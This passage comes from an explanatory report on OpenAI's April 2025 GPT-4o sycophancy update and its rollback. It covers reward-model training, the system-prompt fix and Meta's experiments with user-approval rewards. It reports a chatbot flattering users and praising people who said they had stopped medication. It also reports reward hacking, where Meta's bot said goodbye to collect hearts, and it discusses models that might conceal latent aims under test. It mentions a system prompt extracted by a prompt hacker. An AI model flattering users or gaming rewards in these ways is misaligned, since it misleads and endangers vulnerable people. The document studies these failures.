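# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: how a visible training failure arose and what it shows about latent goals

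## How ChatGPT is trained, and what sycophancy and latent goals mean

The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback was OpenAI's withdrawal, in late April 2025, of an update to the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with them too readily and encouraged some of them in harmful plans. Users noticed, and within days OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. It then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The behaviour was unintended and came out of OpenAI's ordinary training process.

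GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, the one used unless a user picked another. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts. The name "GPT-4o" covered a series of models. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to the second and longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, OpenAI ran a new round of training, often combining many small changes that staff had tested separately.

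In August 2024, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not yet describe in detail how the new version's answers differed. So well before April 2025, the company was releasing changes in behaviour on the evidence that users liked them.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

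OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a web page that introduced an early assistant model named InstructGPT, shows how the older GPT-3 responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced a list of further requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage. A page with one such request may well list others, so the output is quite a good prediction of the text that would follow, even though it is useless as an answer.

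Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into something that answers people. The first part is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes a good reply to the moon question, in a few sentences a small child could follow, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. OpenAI also uses replies written by existing models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs. InstructGPT answered the moon question by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see.

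Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce particular text piece by piece, whereas reinforcement learning scores whole responses and indicates only which ones are better. The model can therefore find ways of scoring well that nobody demonstrated.

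People cannot read and score every reply that a model writes in training, so developers build a substitute, a reward model, which predicts the score people would give. Ouyang and colleagues' method has been public since 2022. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. The reward model assigns every reply a number $r$, and training adjusts those numbers until they fit the contractors' choices under this rule:

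$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, people have a predicted 50% chance of picking either one. The predicted chance that they pick the higher-scoring reply rises to about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2.

The formula has no term for truth. A reply scores high if people like the contractors would choose it, for whatever reason. Accuracy raises the score when they notice errors and mark them down, but a pleasant reply can still score high if they miss its errors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Even the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the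 developers want, and warns that training can optimize it too strongly.

ChatGPT's training in 2025 combined several reward signals. OpenAI said these were based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published principles, and whether users like them. A program can check some of these, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, while others depend on someone's opinion. OpenAI added that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. It did not publish the weights or the formula that combines the signals, but a weighted average is enough to show why the weights matter.

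Suppose the model writes two replies to the moon question. One is plain and accurate. The other opens by telling the parent what a brilliant question this is, and gets a detail wrong. Let the plain reply score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for being liked, and the gushing one 0.7 and 0.9. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Weight on accuracy / on being liked | Plain reply | Gushing reply |
|---|---|---|
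| 80% / 20% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Training favours the plain reply under the first set of weights and the gushing one under the second, although the replies and everyone's opinions of them are the same in both rows. Over many prompts, a difference of that size can become a consistent style of answering. In the April update, OpenAI changed the mix by adding, among other things, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

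### The Model Spec

The "published principles" in that list are the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI first released it in 2024 and has revised it many times, most recently in August 2026. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the April episode by four former US government technologists, quotes its passage on sycophancy, which says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Under the Spec, the facts in an answer should stay the same whatever opinion the user attaches to the question, and users who ask for criticism of their work should get it.

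OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, written mainly for human readers, and does not claim that current models meet it. Training can accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with the Spec, and OpenAI says it treats such cases as serious bugs. The Spec already had a rule against flattery in April 2025, but training weighed agreement with the Spec alongside other considerations, including whether users liked the answer.

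### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary English, "sycophancy" implies a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for measuring the trait in chatbots, collects dictionary definitions, and most of them mention self-seeking. A sycophant in this sense praises powerful people insincerely to get something from them. Researchers who study language models mostly drop the motive and describe the behaviour. This report does the same, using "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to put agreeing with, praising or validating the user ahead of truth or the user's own interests. The definition should leave open whether anything like a motive lies behind this behaviour. The Georgetown brief comes close to assuming a motive when it explains AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

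The phrase "at the expense of" in the definition distinguishes sycophancy from warmth, politeness and honest agreement. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is about to quit her job to sell candles, that she has two months' savings, and that she thinks it is a good plan. A warm reply might say that it is easy to see how much this means to her, but that two months' savings is not much and she could try the weekend markets first. A polite reply might thank her for setting out the figures and advise her not to resign yet. If she had planned to keep her job until the candles had paid her rent for six months, calling the plan sensible would be honest agreement. A sycophantic reply to her actual plan would call it visionary and urge her to hand in her notice.

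Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this intuition into a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief, a hope or a view of themselves. The reply must move towards that cue. And the move must compromise what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a shaky premise unexamined or failing to make a needed correction. The visionary-candles reply meets all three conditions. The warm reply fails at least the third, because it still includes the warning about savings. Li and colleagues state explicitly that politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy are not sycophancy on their own.

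They have tried their proposed test on only 48 examples so far, and its third condition leaves plenty to judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes the meaning of "sycophancy" as still contested. Researchers broadly agree that a model should not change its substantive judgement to please someone. They agree less about "social" sycophancy, which covers praise, validation and going along with the user's framing, because whether that is a fault depends on the context. This is difficult for developers because they want post-training to produce a friendly manner. Lambert credits learning from human preferences with the warm and engaging style that people now expect from chatbots.

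Flattery and agreement can also occur separately, as *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that they are distinct behaviours inside the model as well as in its output. A release test for false agreement could therefore give a good result for a model that excessively praises everything its users write. The 2025 paper counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers the same question correctly when it is asked neutrally. Without that check, a model that doesn't know the answer looks like one that is deferring to the user.

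### Latent goals and the meanings of "hidden"

A latent goal is an aim that guides a model's behaviour across situations but does not show in its ordinary outputs. "Aim" here means that the model's behaviour changes with the circumstances but tends towards the same result. It does not imply feelings or conscious intent.

Sycophancy is a good illustration because two different dispositions could produce it. Training might give a model a habit of praise, so that it compliments everyone, including people who find compliments irritating. Or training might give it a disposition to win approval by whatever means work. That second model would flatter the candle-seller, be blunt with a user who rates bluntness highly, and write code that passes the tests and does little else for a programmer who only glances at the test results. In a casual chat with someone who enjoys praise, the two models could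 produce the same words. In its discussion of the Model Spec, OpenAI says more generally that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in a new kind of situation.

Concealment is behaviour that a model chooses in order to keep an aim or an action from being noticed. A goal can stay latent without being concealed, simply because no one has yet put the model in a situation that would bring it out. Similarly, a model conceals a fault it left in some code if it edits the log so that the reviewer will find nothing, but not if the reviewer simply never looks.

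People use "hidden" for all of this, and the word covers at least three situations that call for different responses.

- The evaluators overlooked the behaviour. The flattery in the April update was there in the text of the replies, but OpenAI had no test before launch that tracked sycophancy. The cure is to look, which may take work but meets no resistance.
- The user cannot check the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can read every word of a confident, mistaken reply and still have no means of telling that it is wrong. Georgetown Law cites a warning from earlier research that models may give wrong answers which look right on tasks too hard for people to supervise. The user's thumbs-up is then sincere, and rewards the error. More raters of the same kind would not help; the raters need expertise, tools or time that the user lacked.
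- The model is deliberately concealing something. Here a new test may itself change the behaviour, because a model that can tell it is under test has a reason to behave well for as long as the test lasts. A clean result is weaker evidence than it would be in the other two cases.

The Georgetown brief also reports concern among AI experts that later sycophancy will be more skilful and harder to detect than the April version. "Harder to detect" might mean that the wording is subtler and evaluators miss it, that users cannot verify the claims, or that the model hides what it is doing. Only the last involves concealment, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

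Users could see the April 2025 failure in ChatGPT's replies. What, if anything, can we learn from it about aims that a model might have but not show?

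## The update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release notes for 25 April, OpenAI promised better decisions about when GPT-4o saves memories (facts about a user that it can draw on in later conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which it hoped would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards useful results. Nothing in the notes suggested that the model would praise users more.

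Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The technology site Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI offered no new benchmark scores, because improvements of this kind are hard to measure, and that the new version was available only in ChatGPT. Outside developers could not yet build it into their own software through OpenAI's API. OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. That may be true of the company's official channels, but Altman had told the public that the model's personality had improved.

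The same day, a user on X complained to Altman that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By Saturday he had also conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (slang for praising lavishly), as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

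The user wrote "lately" when the rollout was about a day old, so the complaint probably covered the previous version too. Future Perfect's *When an AI tells you you're perfect* confirms that people had already found GPT-4o excessively flattering after an update in late March.

Over the weekend the complaints multiplied. Someone on OpenAI's forum started a thread, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, listing posts that had risen to the top of Reddit within 12 hours. One was titled "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" In another, the poster complained that the model had treated its user as a prophet after fewer than six messages. Well-known people in the industry also complained, including Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in 2023, and Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face.

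VentureBeat (2025) quoted a Reddit user whose friend had been asking ChatGPT for help with a troubled relationship. The user wrote that ChatGPT had been quite good at this before but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. An X user shared a message from his sister, who does not work in technology and was finding the chatbot hard to trust. Both reports are second-hand, but unlike most of the examples that became famous, they concern people who were using ChatGPT in earnest.

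OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for those two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He also said that some parts were very good, and promised some fixes that day and others during the week. When a user asked for the old personality back, he replied that OpenAI would eventually need to offer several options.

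### What ChatGPT wrote

Many of the best-known exchanges came from people testing how bad an idea ChatGPT would approve. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" would make a good business, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times). Another claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the choice was not "wrong" but "just revealing", according to CNN (2025), which called the scenario clearly made up.

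A Reddit user gave ChatGPT a plan to sell "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", in a reply that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog as his favourite example of the problem (Willison, 2025). The words "gag gift" make it look as if ChatGPT got the joke and was playing along. But according to the user, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the business, which a friend who was joking would not have done.

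Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, tested ChatGPT by using misspelled, ungrammatical English to ask about his IQ. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, higher than at least 98% of people, and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults" his mind. A few lines of chat are not enough to estimate anyone's IQ, and the errors in his gave even less reason to choose a high number.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a user observed that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, the model agreed and said that noticing this showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most". A model that was good at winning approval would presumably have stopped complimenting the user after that complaint. The reply looks more like a habit of praise, though a single exchange is weak evidence.

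Another tester pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT supplied them, including a line about the "clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report that DeepLearning.AI's article cites. The user had asked for this encouragement, but ChatGPT was wrong to comply because someone who really was starving could have sent the same message.

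A prompt about paranoia came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account often critical of AI companies. The writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT thanked the writer for their trust and said it was proud of them "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat called the message an example prompt when it first reported the exchange on 28 April, and wrote two days later that the user had been pretending (VentureBeat, 2025). Some later accounts omit this detail. Georgetown Law, for instance, describes a user who claimed to have stopped medication and to be hearing the signals, without mentioning a test.

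In a similar exchange, which may have been sincere, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their "meds" and gone through a spiritual awakening. CNN quoted the answer: "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Tom Gerken traced the story to a Reddit user in his BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, and OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Neither outlet established whether the user had really stopped taking medication or was testing the chatbot like the others.

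| Exchange | Was the user testing ChatGPT? |
|---|---|
| Soggy cereal café | Yes, the question was mockery |
| Toaster and trolley | Almost certainly |
| "Shit on a stick" | Yes, a gag |
| Misspelled IQ question | Yes |
| Complaint about praise | Apparently not |
| Eating disorder | Yes, feigned |
| Radio signals | Yes, a critic's example prompt |
| Stopped medication, spiritual awakening | Unknown |

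Many of these exchanges were tests, but that matters little for judging what the model would write. ChatGPT received only the text and any stored memories or instructions, so it had no way to tell a critic from a patient. The screenshots are nearly useless for estimating how often it wrote such replies, because people post the ones that astonish them. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages or personal settings that shaped the answer. OpenAI gave no figure for how common these replies were in its two posts about the episode.

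### The change to the system prompt

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem late on Sunday night by rewriting part of the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, which users normally do not see. Editing the prompt changes the text the model responds to but not the trained model, so a company can do it within hours.

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but people can sometimes trick a model into repeating them. The prompt hacker @elder_plinius had extracted the prompts from before and after the change, and Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

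| Prompt | Instruction | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Adapt to the user's "tone and preference" | Let the user's manner and wishes shape the replies more as the conversation goes on |
| Old | "Try to match the user's vibe" and way of speaking | Be excited with an excited user and gloomy with a gloomy one |
| Old | "You want the conversation to feel natural" | Avoid sounding stiff or scripted |
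| Old | Respond to what the user provides, with "genuine curiosity" | Take up the user's subject and show interest in it |
| New | "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" | Stay friendly, but not at the price of the truth |
| New | "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" | Get to the point, and give praise only where there is a reason for it |
| New | Maintain "professionalism and grounded honesty" that represents OpenAI | Keep some distance, and answer as the company's representative |

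The old passage instructs the model to follow the user's lead and does not mention honesty. Its most hazardous instruction is probably to match the user's "vibe", a loose word for mood or manner. Matching the mood of someone who is pleased with a new recipe is harmless, but when a user writes that they have been thinking more clearly than ever since stopping their medication, the same instruction encourages the model to share their elation. The new passage sets a limit that does not depend on the user's mood, and the word "ungrounded" still allows earned praise.

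OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line in the old system prompt had not caused the sycophancy, according to a correction Willison added to his post. He had at first introduced the old passage as the cause. The correction also said that the new prompt was a temporary measure during the rollback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had encouraged the belief that the prompt was to blame when he wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the update.

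If they were right, the line cannot by itself explain why ChatGPT's behaviour changed that week. It might still have made the problem worse after OpenAI trained the model to be more agreeable, but nobody has published a test of the old and new prompts on the same model. McLaughlin claimed only that GPT-4o should now be "slightly better".

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, also gave a reason to expect little from a new prompt. He pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and instructions cannot simply switch it off. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, similarly said in a Reddit question-and-answer session after the rollback that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt a tool to make a model reliably good at something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

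### The rollback and OpenAI's two explanations

On Monday 28 April OpenAI started replacing the model itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe staff gathering that day in an impromptu war room at the San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. The replacement took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier model overnight, and paying users followed on Tuesday. Everyone had it by late that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

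OpenAI published its first explanation on the same Tuesday, 29 April. It admitted that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback, but it did not explain this cause fully. The company promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and the system prompt, and to let more people test new versions before release. It also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

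That last promise treats the episode partly as a matter of taste, and the post says that no single default could suit everyone who uses ChatGPT. This is partly right, since Jang reported that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich version and found it good for brainstorming. But a choice of personalities mainly helps people who find gushing irritating, and does little for someone who has stopped taking medication and is glad to be told that this was brave.

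Willison called the first post "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a fault in a chatbot's personality. The second post, on 2 May, was much longer and described a more serious problem. In April OpenAI had written that sycophantic conversations could be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". In May it wrote that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. It said this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

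OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It conceded that its release notes had told users too little. Most of the new material dealt with how the company trains and tests its models, and why it had launched this one even though some of its testers thought something felt off.

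### Which version came back

OpenAI said that it had restored "an earlier version" of GPT-4o, without naming it. Published accounts disagree by four months. DeepLearning.AI's article names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to the update of late March 2025, known internally as GG. (Staff called the withdrawn version HH.)

The evidence for a return to the March version is much stronger. OpenAI wrote in its release notes for 29 April that it had "reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o", and in its second post it referred to a return to "the previous GPT-4o version". In the same release notes, the last update before 25 April is dated 27 March. To return to the November version, OpenAI would also have had to discard that update and another from 29 January. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back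 no further than March because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They do not say who told them this, but they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and their account fits what OpenAI published.

DeepLearning.AI's article gives no source for its claim. The mistake, if it is one, may come from how OpenAI labels its models for developers. OpenAI released the March version to them as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that always points to the model ChatGPT is currently using, and promised a version with a fixed date later. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, warned at the time that this label was risky to build on because the model behind it changes without notice. Someone looking through the dated names for the version before April's could easily have missed the March version and chosen November's. This is a guess, but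 the article also gives the withdrawn update a dated name, gpt-4o-2025-04-25, although developers could not use that version through the API when it came out.

Altman criticised "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG, the March version, among them. If they are right, OpenAI removed the worst version and restored one that its chief executive had described two days earlier as too sycophantic. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That was a sensible answer, but it is only one reply to one reporter, and people had complained about the March version's flattery before the April update.

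## How a reward for user approval produces flattery

In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI explained how the training had gone wrong. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably amplified the shift.

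A week after the release, OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no ablations, experiments in which developers retrain a model without one ingredient to see what difference it made. It also didn't explain what the primary signal rewards, how much influence that signal lost, or what fresher data had to do with flattery. So nobody outside the company can tell whether the same update without the thumbs signal would still have produced flattery.

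Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI reviewed what went into HH, the withdrawn version, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked. This account names one cause, while OpenAI describes several changes acting together. The two accounts are consistent if the thumbs signal caused most of the flattery and the other changes allowed it to. But "exchanges users liked" could refer to the new reward signal or to popular conversations that OpenAI gave the model to imitate, and the article leaves this unclear.

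The thumbs signal can explain at most the increase in GPT-4o's flattery in April, when the signal was introduced. People had been complaining about flattery since the March update, so something else, perhaps an older signal, must have made that version flatter people.

### From weights to probabilities

The earlier example of the two moon-landing replies showed that changing the weights can reverse which reply scores higher. How often a trained model writes each reply also depends on how likely it was to write them before training and how much training changes the model.

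Developers usually penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, because a model that chases reward without limit can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Training then aims to maximize

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{drift}$$

where "drift" measures how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones (technically, their Kullback–Leibler divergence) and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible solution gives each reply $y$ a new probability in proportion to its old one:

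$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}, \qquad r(y) = w_{\text{primary}}\, r_{\text{primary}}(y) + w_{\text{user}}\, r_{\text{user}}(y)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every reply and then scales the results to add up to 1. A high reward multiplies a reply's old probability by a large factor, and a small $\beta$ makes the factors more extreme.

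*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) on this formula, which it treats as an ideal that practical training methods approximate. In the paper, $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here. OpenAI did not mention a drift penalty in its account of the April update, so what follows illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct what the company did.

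In the example of the woman who wants to quit her job and sell candles on two months' savings, suppose the starting model replies candidly 80% of the time and flatters her 20% of the time. The primary reward is 1.0 for the candid reply and 0.4 for the flattering one. The user reward, which represents the ratings she and people like her would give, is 0.3 for the candid reply and 1.0 for the flattering one. Let $\beta$ be 0.2. These numbers are invented, and a real model has far more than two possible replies.

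| Weight on primary / user reward | Score of candid reply | Score of flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 54% |

In the second row, the candid reply scores half of 1.0 plus half of 0.3, or 0.65. Dividing by 0.2 gives 3.25, and $e^{3.25}$ is about 25.8. Multiplying by the old probability of 0.8 gives 20.6. The same steps give 6.6 for the flattering reply, so its new probability is 6.6 / (20.6 + 6.6), or 24%. The flattering reply scores higher in this row but is still less common, because the model started out much more likely to give the candid reply.

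With the primary reward alone, training cuts flattery from 20% to 1%. This fits one reading of OpenAI's remark about holding sycophancy in check, which is that the starting model already tended to flatter and one of the rewards reduced that tendency. Halving the weight of that reward without replacing it would raise flattery from 1% to about 5%. Giving the other half of the weight to the user reward raises it to 24%. OpenAI described the effects of both weakening the primary reward and adding the user reward, but did not say how large either was.

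The example also suggests how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Each 0.1 of weight moved from the primary reward to the user reward multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.9. The first step raises flattery from 1.2% to 2.3%, which a tester could easily miss, but raising the user reward's weight from 0.6 to 0.7 increases flattery from 38% to 54%. This may have happened in April, when each change had looked beneficial in its own test, but without ablations it is only a guess.

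The probability of flattery also depends on the drift penalty. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it would be 25% at a $\beta$ of 1 and 85% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. If the starting model never wrote the flattering reply, no reward could produce it, at least in this idealized picture, because the formula only multiplies the starting model's probabilities.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

The closest published parallel to the April update is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, with three different weights on a signal of user approval and tested them on the public.

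Han and colleagues used the "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message, as their signal. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to users returning. A ten-percentage-point increase in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

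The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 for all three.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
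| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users rarely give hearts, so a 28% increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%, based on Han and colleagues' 95% interval. They randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent. Prompts from the same person tend to be similar, so the interval is probably too narrow.

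The helpfulness score is the average output of a reward model trained on annotators' choices. If this model works like $r$ in the formula for comparing two replies, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and aggressive versions is a modest loss, with annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Safety violations, which Han and colleagues counted on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, rose at the first step and then stayed level. One likely reason is that people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. The heart model sometimes scored justified refusals low, and filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped.

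The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one published comparison, a user greets the chatbot and the high-scoring reply is "It was nice chatting with you", followed by an offer of help and good wishes for the day. In another, the aggressive version answers gibberish by saying goodbye, and says it again on each of the next two turns.

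People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The heart model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even to people who had just arrived. Although a farewell had been a sign of a satisfied user, saying goodbye more often did not make users more satisfied. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for behaviour that scores well on a reward without doing what the developers wanted.

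At the aggressive setting, predicted hearts made up 0.3 of a total weight of 1.3, less than a quarter, yet the chatbot changed noticeably. (The weights worked somewhat differently from those in the candle example, because Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts.) Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their experiment cannot show whether the chatbot agreed more with people who were wrong. There is still a reason to worry, because the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Any resistance to pleasant falsehoods had to come from the other rewards, which is the role OpenAI gave to its primary signal.

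A later Meta team decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the fictional characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether the user would keep talking, and found several biases that reinforcement learning could exploit.

Users often ignore an early clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that comes later, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied with the activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score well by identifying the activity rather than evaluating the reply. The predictor also gave too much weight to how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

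Nie and colleagues also found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They describe this as reproducing ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, but it is the same pattern as Meta's goodbyes. Wishing someone a good night is mere courtesy, so the finding supports OpenAI's diagnosis only in the general sense that ratings reward things that happen to accompany a pleasant conversation.

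The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model had learned to score well with one particular reward model. It won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version according to that reward model, which was trained on conversations with the public, well above the usual 50–65%. According to a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, it won only 43.7%. In live tests, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Afterwards the team used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only as extra scores for choosing which replies to imitate, while the main reward came from trained annotators.

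That evidence comes partly from a small study, and the team says it is still an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues were also trying to increase engagement, not to protect users from flattery. They rejected training directly on thumbs ratings because it worked badly even for increasing engagement.

### How much people prefer agreement

Cheerfulness and goodbyes are matters of manner. A reward produces sycophancy in the full sense only if people also rate agreement highly when they are wrong, or when the reply should at least have questioned them.

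In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), published about eighteen months before the April update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in data developers were already using for training. They took pairs of replies that people had compared and described each pair by 23 features, including whether a reply was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply people had chosen. It was right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

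Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs or if it was truthful. These preferences conflict only when the user is wrong. The rater's choice then depends on which preference is stronger and on whether the rater can tell that the user is wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested people's reactions directly in two experiments. In one, 804 people read a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being that person and read either GPT-4o's verdict or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions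 to either approve or disapprove of what they had done.

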